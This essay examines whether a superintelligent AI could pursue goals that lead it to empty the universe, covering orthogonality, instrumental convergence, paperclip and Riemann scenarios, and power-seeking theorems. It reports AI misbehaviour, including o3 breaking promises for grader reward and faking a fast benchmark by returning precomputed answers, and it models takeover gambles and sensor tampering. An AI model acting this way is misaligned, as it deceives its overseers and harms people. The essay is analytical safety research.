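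Some goals seem to clash with good reasoning. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit called this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be extremely intelligent, in the sense of being good at planning.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, borrows a reply from the philosopher Sharon Street. Her character Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books surgery without anaesthetic for a Tuesday to save money. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She plans poorly because her goals effectively change twice a week. An AI that always wants an empty universe doesn't have this problem.

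Petersen then argues that ethics might enter while an AI is still working out what its goal means. Nobody can fully specify even "paperclips" in advance. Does a clip 20 nanometres long count, or one too flimsy to hold paper? The AI would have to learn such details, but if it learns them by some standard, that standard seems to be its real final goal. Petersen's solution is coherence, which means adjusting goals and beliefs until they fit together. An AI that reasons this way would see its designers as earlier participants in the same project and take their intentions into account. It would find no sharp line between their projects and everybody else's, so it would weigh everyone's goals together. Petersen thinks this is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

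The argument has many steps, and Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30 percent. The step from the designers' intentions to everyone's goals seems the weakest, since an AI could use what its designers meant as a clue to its own goal without caring about other people's goals. Petersen also exempts goals simple enough that an AI wouldn't have to learn them. "As little matter as possible" may be one of those. An AI would still have to settle some questions about it, such as whether light counts as matter, but fewer than it would for "useful paperclips".

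### Evolution and selection pressure

Some critics accept that an AI could have strange goals but argue that those goals wouldn't last. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, grants that a highly intelligent AI devoted to making paperclips could exist and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality. But it argues that such an AI would have to keep its idea of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changed beyond recognition, and resist every redesign that would make its motives more adaptive. Rivals that wanted intelligence and power for their own sake wouldn't have to do this, so they would win over time. An earlier essay, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, compares an AI's first goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which some small disturbance will eventually knock over for good.

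The pencil comparison leaves out that an AI with a goal has a reason to keep that goal stable. It can check its copies for changes, and selection has little effect if the copies don't vary. The 2026 essay gives more weight to the objection that one AI might defeat all its rivals before selection has much effect. It replies that keeping such a position forever would be extremely hard and would still demand ever more intelligence. That may be true, but an AI can pursue intelligence as a means of keeping its position. The essay names results that would count against its argument, including one researchers could look for: very capable models that keep their literal training targets while their understanding of the world changes.

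If an AI that aims to empty the world also plans to destroy its own hardware, it will leave no successors, so selection among competing AIs should work against this goal. But selection would have to remove the AI before it succeeded, because afterwards there would be no competitors left.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis doesn't describe real intelligence at all. In animals, knowledge and values evolved together. A bitter taste is both a prediction that the berry is poisonous and a push to spit it out. Values also tell an animal which facts deserve attention, and a planner without them faces the frame problem, the impossibility of checking everything that might be relevant. Heylighen uses chess to show the scale. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game can go in

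$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

ways, more than there are particles in the universe. He concludes that a machine devoted to a single utility function would drown in possibilities. Language models avoid this because they learned from human writing what a plausible next step looks like, and they absorbed human values in the process. Asked to design a paperclip factory, a language model would never propose people as raw material, and Heylighen puts the probability at zero.

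Nothing could search all those possibilities, as he says, but chess programs beat every human player without doing so, and they choose which moves to examine only by what helps them win. A system has to know a lot about a goal to judge what is relevant to it, but it can know this without caring about people. The claim about language models also seems too confident. OpenAI's o3 also learned from human writing, yet late in training it usually broke its promise if it expected its grader to reward that.

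### Concluding that nothing matters

Some speculate that an AI could reason its way out of its goals. In one version, it examines every possible goal, finds that nothing matters, and stops. This assumes that nothing matters and that an agent should give up goals that don't matter. The first premise undermines the second, because if nothing matters, it doesn't matter whether an agent keeps pointless goals. An AI that simply wants paperclips also doesn't need to ask whether they matter.

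Arbital describes a similar mistake in people. Someone might believe that a real moral truth must persuade every mind, notice that no moral argument persuades a machine that values paperclips, and conclude that there are no moral truths. The machine wouldn't draw that conclusion, because its goals don't depend on whether values have to persuade everyone.

An engineer could supply the missing premise by giving an AI the final goal "do whatever truly matters". This AI does have a reason to ask, and it might become fairly sure that the answer is "nothing". Let $p$ be the probability it gives to that answer. If nothing matters, every action is worth the same amount $c$. If something does, an action has some expected value $V(a)$. Then

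$$EU(a) = p\,c + (1-p)\,V(a)$$

The term $p\,c$ is the same for every action, so the AI's choice depends only on $V(a)$. As long as it can assign a number to $V(a)$, it will act as if something matters even when $p$ is 0.999, and it would be indifferent only if $p$ were exactly 1.

The belief that nothing matters gives the AI no reason to remove matter, whether or not the AI is certain of it, because the belief implies that no outcome is better than another.

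### A benevolent AI that prefers non-existence

*Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, describes a more coherent route to an empty world. Anti-natalism is the view that it is wrong to bring new beings into existence. Metzinger's superintelligence concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on this planet. It knows that people can't see this because evolution has given them an "existence bias", a deep attachment to staying alive. It then decides to act benevolently. In the German version, *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* (2017), the AI understands the importance of altruism and judges that a human life contains more suffering than joy.

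This AI has a purpose. Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, describes it as a system that people build to help them with ethical deliberation, and that may come to understand their values better than they do. Its reasoning starts from a concern for others, and an indifferent agent would not be moved by the same findings about suffering.

The concern for others isn't enough by itself either. Suppose a typical life contains 40 units of joy and 60 of suffering. If the AI subtracts the suffering from the joy, the life comes to −20, which is worse than the 0 for never having lived. But a superintelligence able to end all births could probably also cure diseases. If it cut the suffering to 10 units, the same life would come to +30, and the AI would favor more such lives. To prefer non-existence, it has to believe either that it can't reduce suffering that far or that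 no amount of joy makes up for suffering. The second belief is close to negative utilitarianism, the view that what matters is reducing suffering, and nobody can establish it just by measuring how people feel.

Even with that premise, Metzinger's AI would have no reason to destroy rocks or stars, because they don't suffer. A planet without self-conscious beings would satisfy it. Müller and Cannon also think there are arguments for human extinction as the ethically best outcome, and note that it might not involve harming anyone, for example if people stopped having children.

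Other moral premises would lead a superintelligence to fill the universe. Häggström cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an AI that accepts hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that pleasure is the only good. It would turn as much matter as possible into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so this AI would kill everyone too, but it would have reason to keep every atom.

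## How one ordinary goal could end in catastrophe

An AI could wipe people out without having a moral theory. In the two best-known scenarios, it has an ordinary goal, either making office supplies or proving a theorem, and people die because it wants to use the matter around them to achieve that goal.

### Paperclips and prime numbers

In 2003, Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. At first it may run a factory well, which is all its owners wanted. But its goal includes neither the factory nor any limit on how many paperclips people can use. More steel means more paperclips, so the AI looks for more steel, then for more mines, then for a way around the people who object. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes the AI eventually fooling people, amassing resources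 and turning as much matter as it can into paperclips. In Bostrom's 2012 version, the AI counts every paperclip in its future light cone, the part of space and time it could ever affect, so it has no reason to stop at Earth.

The other scenario concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that an AI trying to prove it might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search through proofs faster. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a larger version. As Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, somebody asks an AI to prove the hypothesis, and it turns the solar system into "computronium", a hypothetical material that does as much computing as possible.

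The paperclip machine needs matter for its product and can always improve its result by making more, while the machine working on the Riemann hypothesis needs matter only for its tools and would be done after a single proof. The Riemann scenario is more unsettling because people often give AI systems hard mathematical problems, but nobody would ask for infinitely many paperclips.

Both stories assume that the machine can always find a use for more resources, that it values nothing except its one goal, and that it can overpower anyone who tries to stop it. A paperclip machine that couldn't overpower people, for example, might make the most paperclips by running the factory well and keeping its owners happy.

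### Unlimited effort on a limited goal

A finite goal doesn't guarantee that the AI will stop. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Suppose it scores 1 if it has made 32 good ones and 0 otherwise. After inspecting them and replacing any bad ones, it is 99.9 percent sure that it has succeeded. Another round of inspection would raise this to 99.99 percent, adding 0.0009 to its expected score. The gain shrinks tenfold with each further round but never reaches zero. If inspecting uses up nothing it values, the AI will keep inspecting and keep acquiring resources to build better instruments.

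A factory manager would stop after a round or two of checking, because she has better things to do than become slightly more certain about paperclips. The AI has no other use for its time, so it would keep checking. The same reasoning applies to an AI that has found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since it could always use the resources of another planet to check the proof for mistakes. Some researchers have tried to design goals that an AI could treat as sufficiently achieved, but those designs have their own problems.

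A goal without an upper limit also makes very poor gambles attractive. Suppose a paperclip maximizer can make $10^{12}$ paperclips by working for its owners, while the iron in the Earth would be enough for about $10^{27}$. If a failed takeover leaves it with none, then attempting one gives more paperclips on average whenever the chance of success is above

$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^{27}} = 10^{-15}$$

or one in a quadrillion. It might still wait for better odds. A machine that wanted only the $10^{12}$ paperclips, and expected its owners to let it make them, would lose by gambling. Overwhelming capability is therefore necessary for the catastrophe but not for an attempt, which a much weaker machine might make and bungle.

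### Why indifference to people would not protect them

Soares argues that a machine with no interest in people wouldn't simply ignore them. Living things contain energy that the machine could use as fuel. The Sun offers far more, but the machine could use both, and it would harvest living things as long as this yielded more energy than it took. Even if it left every plant and animal alone, it might surround the Sun with collectors, and then the Earth would freeze. People could also build a second superintelligence, and killing them may take fewer resources than guarding against a rival.

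One reply is that people are far more powerful than cows and haven't killed them all. Soares says this is because we can't yet turn the same ingredients into something we would rather have. Horses may be a better comparison, since their numbers fell sharply after the car arrived, and those that remain are kept largely because people enjoy having them around.

So people might survive if the machine cared about them a little. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and the machine would lose almost nothing by leaving people that share. Soares answers that making a superintelligence care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is nearly as hard as getting all of its goals right. His claim is probably the most doubtful step in the argument. Language models may have absorbed some lasting concern for people from human writing, though o3's broken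 promises suggest that nobody should rely on it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a mathematical version of the argument about resources. They divide the universe into $n$ regions. The agent gives the final state $s_i$ of each region a score and adds up the scores:

$$U(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i)$$

The agent is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ is the same for every state that region could be in. But it can use resources from one region in another. Suppose it is indifferent to the valley where Ana lives. The valley holds 100 units of energy, and collecting them takes 10. Stripping the valley leaves $U_i$ unchanged and gives the agent 90 more units to use for making paperclips elsewhere.

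A "cheap lunch" is a plan that returns all the resources it uses, as when solar panels eventually generate the energy that went into making them. If the agent is indifferent to a region, carrying out a cheap lunch there never lowers its total score, and it raises the score if the extra resources make a better plan possible elsewhere.

In the model, the agent also trades with the people in the valley, but only while this brings in more than robbing them would. Even an agent that cares about the state of the valley may interfere there, since it may prefer a different state from the one Ana lives in. However, the agent is the only one in the model who acts. Ana's neighbours can't defend the valley and no other AI can oppose the agent, so the result describes what a machine would do if no one could stop it.

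### What very different goals have in common

Instrumental convergence is the idea that this reasoning applies to most goals, not only making paperclips. Bostrom lists five things that would help with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping that goal, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. A sufficiently intelligent agent would notice this and tend to pursue them.

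He allows for exceptions. An AI that could rely on expert advice might gain little from becoming smarter, just as a young sea squirt, once it has permanently attached itself to a suitable rock, digests part of its brain because it no longer needs it. Expansion may also not be worth the resources for an AI that lacks the technology or has rivals as strong as itself.

But for an AI without rivals, expansion could require very few resources. A single von Neumann probe, a hypothetical spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds, could eventually bring in resources from much of the observable universe if its launch succeeded. Bostrom argues that even an AI that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to launch one, because the AI could use distant matter to compute better plans for the planet and to defend it.

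A choice between two train tickets shows how different goals can favour the same action. Ticket A is valid only for the coast, while ticket B is valid for the coast, the mountains or the city. We know nothing about what the traveller likes, so we treat every strict ranking of the three places as equally likely. If the coast comes first, which happens a third of the time, both tickets will do, and the traveller tosses a fair coin. In the other two thirds of cases, only ticket B will do:

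$$P(B) = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6}$$

An indifferent traveller always tosses the coin, and so takes B with a probability of only 1/2. Having a preference makes B more likely, and almost any preference will do. With 100 destinations, all of them on ticket B, the probability that a traveller with a favourite takes B rises to 99.5 percent. But if ticket B carried a tiny risk of stranding its holder, everyone who liked the coast best would take A, and with three destinations the probability would fall from 5/6 to 2/3.

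### Tarsney's theorems about power

Tarsney proves more general results of this kind. Each option in his framework gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from, as ticket B gives a set of destinations. An option confers more power if its set is larger. He makes "larger" precise in four ways and asks how a random agent, one with a randomly generated utility function, would choose:

| What option B offers, compared with option A | What a random agent does |
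|---|---|
| Every lottery that A offers, and others too | Is more likely to take B, but may take A |
| Every lottery that A offers, with room to adjust each one in any direction | Takes B with probability 1 |
| A copy of A's lotteries with some outcomes swapped, and others too | Is at least as likely to take B as A |
| Such a copy, with room to adjust each lottery in any direction | Is more likely to take B, but may take A |

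"Room to adjust" means that the agent can always shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. General-purpose resources such as money and computing power come close to providing this, because they help with nearly any plan. Survival usually fits at least the first row, because a surviving agent can still do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, but it can also do something else.

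The third row is weaker because nobody may want the extra options. Suppose option A gives a 1/2 chance of the coast, 1/3 of the mountains and 1/6 of the city. Option B offers a choice between two lotteries. One gives a 1/2 chance of the mountains and 1/3 of the coast, the other gives 2/3 and 1/6, and both keep the city at 1/6. Option B is more powerful by this definition. But anyone who prefers the coast to the mountains takes A, and anyone with the opposite preference takes B, so a random agent is equally likely to take either.

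Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so they don't fit any row exactly. Tarsney proves that no single measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which option a random agent is more likely to take. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two devices to choose from. A shield rules out any one outcome the agent chooses and makes the other nine equally likely. A booster gives any one outcome the agent chooses a 25 percent chance and divides the rest equally among the other nine.

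An agent that wants only to avoid one of the ten outcomes might value that outcome at 0 and the other nine at 1. The shield is then worth 1 to it and the booster only 11/12. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/4 from the booster and only 1/9 from the shield. Which device a random agent will probably choose depends on how common the two types are, and we can't determine that just by assuming we know nothing about its goals.

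This difficulty largely disappears when an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for an expected utility maximizer, whether its goals are hard or easy to satisfy. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. But an agent may still decide not to seek it. Suppose a successful attempt is worth 1 and a failed one 0. An agent that expects 0.2 without making the attempt will try if the chance of success is above 20 percent, while an agent that already expects 0.95 will try only if it is above 95 percent.

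Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than of one in a world like ours, where even the strongest agents have rivals and seeking power is risky. Speculation about a superintelligence that empties the universe assumes that the AI has such a chance.

One person can gain power in this sense without anyone else losing it. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each has absolute power over it, since any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Power becomes a contest when people want different things and refuse to give way, as they presumably would if a machine had the goal of turning their houses into paperclips.

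### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow (2024) accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that seeking power is one of them. Gallow warns that defining power as the ability to get what one wants makes it useful by definition. Tarsney replies that his theorems are elementary but not empty, since they show that an agent may make sacrifices and take risks to gain power. Gallow also argues that taking power away from people could reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer others to interact with.

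Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a different step, from the claim that something would be useful to an agent to the claim that the agent would do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. And people who do pursue money or influence rarely go as far as trying to rule the world. Someone who predicts catastrophe has to show both that AI systems would pursue power and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

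A paperclip maximizer would go that far, because by definition it has no scruples. Thorstad's objection therefore doesn't refute the scenario as a description of that machine, but it makes the scenario much weaker as a forecast. A forecast also needs an argument that developers will build something similarly single-minded. As Thorstad points out, an AI that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea is misaligned too, but nobody needs to fear it.

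Thorstad also thinks that capable models are less likely to misread their instructions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it said it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering. The answer is good evidence that the model understood the request, but weaker evidence of what a model would do.

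Thorstad's other main target is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In one of their examples, an agent can enter either of two rooms, where it can move around, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. However rewards are assigned to these states, swapping them in every possible way produces at least as many assignments that favour a room as favour shutdown. In this sense, most goals give an agent a reason to stay on.

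Thorstad proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can move freely but only count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there permanently. Either this is an easy fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as equivalent, in which case the number of states was already a poor guide to what an agent would seek.

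The train ticket example has the same weakness. If the mountains and the city are the same to the traveller, there are only two outcomes to rank, and the probability of taking ticket B falls from 5/6 to 3/4.

The swapping is also open to question. In Thorstad's example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the two numbers he would be a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. His upbringing made one set of values far more likely than the other, and an AI's training might do the same. Tarsney would not disagree, because he doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. So we can't use these theorems to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without evidence about what training produces, and that evidence is mixed so far.

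### The Riemann hypothesis in November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled it, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate programs had checked the reasoning.

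*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports another full check that found no errors. Five days after the release, a group from Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of only 76,000 lines, which passed too.

An AI has thus helped complete the task in Minsky's story, and nobody has reported that it tried to seize any computers. The circumstances differed from those in the story, however. Alpöge chose the problem and steered the work. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that this took months of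 expert guidance and that nobody just typed "Solve Riemann". Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, likewise credits patient prompting of a model that Anthropic had not released.

People also decided when the task was finished. They checked the proof many times, as Bostrom's machine would check its 32 paperclips, but then they stopped because they had other things to do. Minsky's machine needed a planet because it searched through proofs by sheer computing power. Alpöge gives much of the credit to new ideas, and a system that can find good ideas needs less extra hardware.

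Snider (2026) argues in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that Claude is now a superhuman mathematician and that people can leave it working unsupervised on a computer for weeks. Claude didn't talk Alpöge into an easier problem, and there were no reports of it breaking into Harvard's mathematics department to look for someone else's solution. Snider concludes that if AI systems can do research at this level before they want much from the wider world, they might help make their successors safe.

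This is evidence against only some forms of the worry. Suppose you had given a 10 percent chance to the view that today's AI systems grab whatever they can reach when they get a hard problem, and you thought that, if so, an incident was 90 percent likely. After a November without one, you should lower the 10 percent to about 1 percent. But if an AI would do this only once it could overpower everyone, you would also expect no incident in November, so you have no reason to lower the probability of that view. Snider also expects that security measures introduced after the Hugging Face break-in would have stopped Claude from hacking into the department. To the extent that such measures restrained Claude, the lack of incidents is weaker evidence of what it would do without them.

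Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares the proof to a company's announcement that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. That is not yet weapons-grade, but the same process might soon enrich it further. He expects the methods to work for anything people can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. Williams, by contrast, considers the possibility that an AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, in which case it would be far from able to take over a solar system.

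Nobody has tested an AI that has an open-ended goal, no person directing it and a realistic chance of taking what would serve that goal. A reader of Snider's essay suspects that today's alignment methods will fail the first time a superintelligence has a strong reason to get around them. Bostrom similarly predicted in 2012 that an AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would cooperate only as long as cooperation gave it the most digits.

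## What objective would make removing all matter the best plan

A paperclip maximizer might take the Earth apart, but it would keep the matter to make paperclips. An AI that removed all matter would need a different objective, which we can look for by starting from the act and working backward. The forum post *What about an AI that's SUPPOSED to kill us?* suggests a similar, purely theoretical exercise. People would write down objectives of increasing severity, from killing all humans to eliminating all matter, and look for other objectives that resemble them, so that developers can avoid those.

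An AI may have many reasons to kill people, but removing every atom is its best plan only if its objective meets four conditions:

1. It is a world-directed objective, about how the world is, and not a sensor-directed one, about what the AI's own instruments report.
2. It covers all of space and a very long future.
3. It gives little or no value to anything that needs matter.
4. No cheaper plan scores as well.

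The obvious candidate is a quiet objective, one that scores outcomes higher the less noise, motion or activity they contain. Only some quiet objectives meet all four conditions.

### Removing matter to stop the noise

Suppose an AI loses 1 point for every time step in which the universe contains noise. It can leave matter alone or remove all of it. Removal costs 50 points at the start and takes 10 steps, during which the noise continues. The AI's discount factor is 0.99, so each step counts 1 percent less than the one before. Its total loss under each plan is

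$$\text{leave} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100$$

$$\text{remove} = 50 + \sum_{t=0}^{9} 0.99^t \approx 50 + 9.6 = 59.6$$

The AI removes all matter. More generally, if removal costs $K$ points and takes $T$ steps, and the discount factor is $\gamma$, removal is the better plan when

$$\frac{\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma} > K$$

The left side is what the silence after removal is worth to the AI at the start. Here that is 90.4 points, and the AI gives up only 50 points to get it.

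A less patient AI would leave matter alone. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would lose 10 points by doing so and 56.5 by removing the matter, because an endless silence that starts ten steps from now is worth only 3.5 points. The two plans score equally at a discount factor of about 0.983.

An AI would set out to clear the galaxy only if it valued a quiet year in the distant future almost as much as a quiet year now. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so clearing it would take tens of thousands of years even at close to the speed of light. If a step is one year and the discount factor is 0.99, a silence that starts 50,000 years from now is worth less than $10^{-200}$ points. An AI with that discount factor might clear its own surroundings, but it would have no reason to start on the galaxy.

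The objective also has to apply everywhere. An AI responsible for silence in one reading room can close the windows and ask people to leave, and noise on other planets does not affect whether it succeeds.

Now go back to a discount factor of 0.99 and suppose the AI also gains $v$ points for every step in which life exists. Removing all matter would end life too, so the AI does it only if

$$90.4 \times (1 - v) > 50$$

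which means that $v$ has to be below about 0.45. At 0.4, leaving matter alone costs 60 points and removing it costs 55.7, so life does not survive. At 0.5 the figures are 50 and 54.8, and it does. The threshold depends on how expensive removal is. If removal cost 80 points, valuing life at 0.12 would be enough to save it.

The AI may also have more than two options. If living things make only a tenth of the noise, an AI that values life at 0.4 could remove everything except them and whatever keeps them alive. With the same 50-point penalty, this plan's total penalty would be only 28.6 points. So even a weak preference for life can matter when the AI can separate living things from other sources of noise.

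Matter would also survive if the AI could quiet it with a smaller penalty than removing it, though the people might not. Suppose the AI can freeze everything in place for a penalty of 20 points, also in 10 steps, and frozen matter makes a tenth as much noise. If the AI places no value on life, it loses 38.6 points in total by freezing matter and still loses 59.6 by removing it. It would prefer freezing as long as frozen matter made less than about a third of the original noise. Removal is the best plan only if partial silence is nearly worthless to the AI, or if the penalty for removal is about as small as for anything else it could do.

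### Switching off the microphone

With a sensor-directed objective, the AI loses a point for noise only when its microphone picks it up. If it can switch the microphone off at a loss of 1 point, its total loss is 1, compared with 59.6 for emptying the universe. Even if an engineer turned the microphone back on every ten steps and the AI lost another point each time it switched it off, it would lose only about 10.5 points in total.

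Some AI systems have interfered with measurements in a similar way. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model's program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. The researchers asked o3 ten times whether this plan was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time.

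This is only indirect evidence about the model's goals. As METR points out, o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests, so it was probably repeating a habit from training. But training on measurements makes such habits likely. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain that an agent rewarded for something in the world may conclude that the reward was the goal, and no observation can disprove that conclusion. If engineers train an AI to keep a building quiet and calculate its reward from a microphone, "keep the building quiet" and "keep the microphone quiet" fit the training data equally well.

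A sensor-directed objective doesn't make an AI safe. After muting its microphone, the AI still has a reason to stop people from repairing the microphone, and a superintelligence might decide that the surest way is to get rid of the people. It would have much less reason to get rid of distant stars, since they don't affect whether the microphone stays muted.

### A state that must never occur

An AI that doesn't care about noise could also have a reason to destroy everything. *Destroying the fabric of the universe as an instrumental goal*, a forum post, considers an AI that wants to keep the world out of a certain state, such as nuclear war. The probability of a nuclear war may never reach zero as long as people and uranium exist, but it is zero in an empty universe. The post concludes that many objectives that only penalize something could be highly dangerous, if destroying everything is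 possible at all.

How much the AI would gain from removing all matter depends on how well it could prevent war by other means. If it can reduce the chance of war to one in a million per century and no further, the chance of a war within a million centuries is still about 63 percent. But if it can also halve the risk every century, the total risk over all time is at most two in a million. Destroying everything is then worthwhile only if the attempt has less than a two-in-a-million chance of starting a war. The AI might prefer to fill the universe with machines that watch for signs of war. A reader of the post mentions a similar outcome and finds it about as worthless as an empty universe.

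The post also says that AI agents have crashed games to avoid a negative reward. Another reader traced this claim to *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games* (2008), in which Salge, Lipski and colleagues bred programs to play a strategy game. Programs that lost were more likely to be eliminated, so crashing the game was an advantage, and several programs developed ways to do it. One did so by combining several complicated actions that human players would instinctively avoid.

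*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects similar stories. In a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, one evolved player won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their copies of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. A different program, playing Tetris, paused the game just before it would have lost.

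None of these programs needed the goal of ending the game. In the first two cases, selection favoured programs whose moves happened to crash something. The computer running the contest also kept working and could still record a winner, but nothing outside the universe could do that if the universe were destroyed.

Any objective that only lists things to avoid, such as wars, noise and unhappy people, gives a perfect score to an empty universe unless it specifically rules that out. The closest parallel in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* is probably a program that had to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, so it made the sorting program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

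### Less surprise

Some theories of the brain have a similar problem. According to the free-energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, living things act so as to avoid surprise. "Surprise" here is a measure of how improbable a sensation $s$ is under the organism's model of the world:

$$\text{surprise}(s) = -\log_2 p(s)$$

A coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and a one-in-a-thousand event has about 10 bits. Critics object that an animal wanting to avoid surprise would find a dark, silent room and never leave. This is called the dark-room problem. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith.

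In 2012, Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed the problem in a dialogue between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. The physicist, Friston, distinguishes how varied an animal's sensations are from how badly its model predicts them. Sensations in a dark room hardly vary, but a creature that expects food and company would find their absence very surprising. Evolution has given most animals such expectations. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the example of an inborn aversion to dehydration. Some animals have evolved to live in caves, and they expect the dark.

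The theorist, Thornton, replies that this saves the principle but makes it nearly empty, because if an animal can have any model at all, whatever it does will count as avoiding surprise. This is a serious objection to the principle as an explanation of behaviour, but it matters less for an AI, because engineers can choose the model. If the model assigns a 99 percent probability to noise at each step, a noisy step has a surprise of about 0.01 bits and a silent one about 6.6, so the AI would keep the noise. If the engineers permanently set the model to assign a high probability to silence, they have in effect given the AI an objective of quiet. Even then, the AI would only be avoiding surprise in its own sensations, so it could stay in a dark room instead of removing all matter.

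Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that minimize surprise and have no other goal. At each step $t$, the agent receives the reward

$$r_t = \log p_{t-1}(s_t)$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is a model fitted to the situations the agent has met so far in that round. The more familiar a situation is, the higher the reward. After 3,000 rounds of training, an agent played Tetris almost perfectly, because a board that fills with blocks keeps looking different and a board with cleared rows looks familiar. In the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs and shoot enemies. A simulated humanoid sliding toward a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. Agents that sought novelty did the opposite, and some threw their humanoid off the cliff.

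The agents developed these skills because events in the games disrupted them. Berseth and colleagues note that in a world where nothing happens on its own, a surprise-minimizing agent may learn only trivial behavior, as the critics of the dark room would expect. In one game, enemies chased the agent through a house with a safe room, and the doors leading to that room moved between rounds. Searching for the doors increased the agent's surprise at first but greatly reduced it later. When the agent also received a bonus for exploring, it learned to accept the early surprise and reach the room.

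An AI that emptied the universe would be making a similar trade on an enormous scale, enduring a long and very noisy demolition for the silence afterward. But the agent in the haunted house didn't need to destroy its enemies, because they couldn't follow it into the safe room. An agent that only wants calm surroundings can usually get them more easily by shutting out disturbances than by removing all matter.

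### Less suffering

Another possible motive is compassion. Strict negative utilitarianism holds that only reducing suffering counts. The philosopher R. N. Smart (1958) objected in *Negative utilitarianism* that this view would justify a "benevolent world-exploder", who painlessly destroys humanity to prevent all its future suffering. According to Knutsson (2019), Ingemar Hedenius had already made the argument in Swedish in 1955, against a theory of his own. Philosophers still discuss it, most recently Tabatabaei (2026) in *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World*.

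Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering, has equally disturbing implications. If someone could kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings, it would require them to do so. The two theories may be equally vulnerable to this kind of objection, but they differ in what they imply about matter. A traditional utilitarian needs atoms to build the happier beings, while a strict negative utilitarian places no value on atoms themselves. Knutsson thinks that no experience is positive. An AI that agreed would meet the condition of valuing nothing that needs matter.

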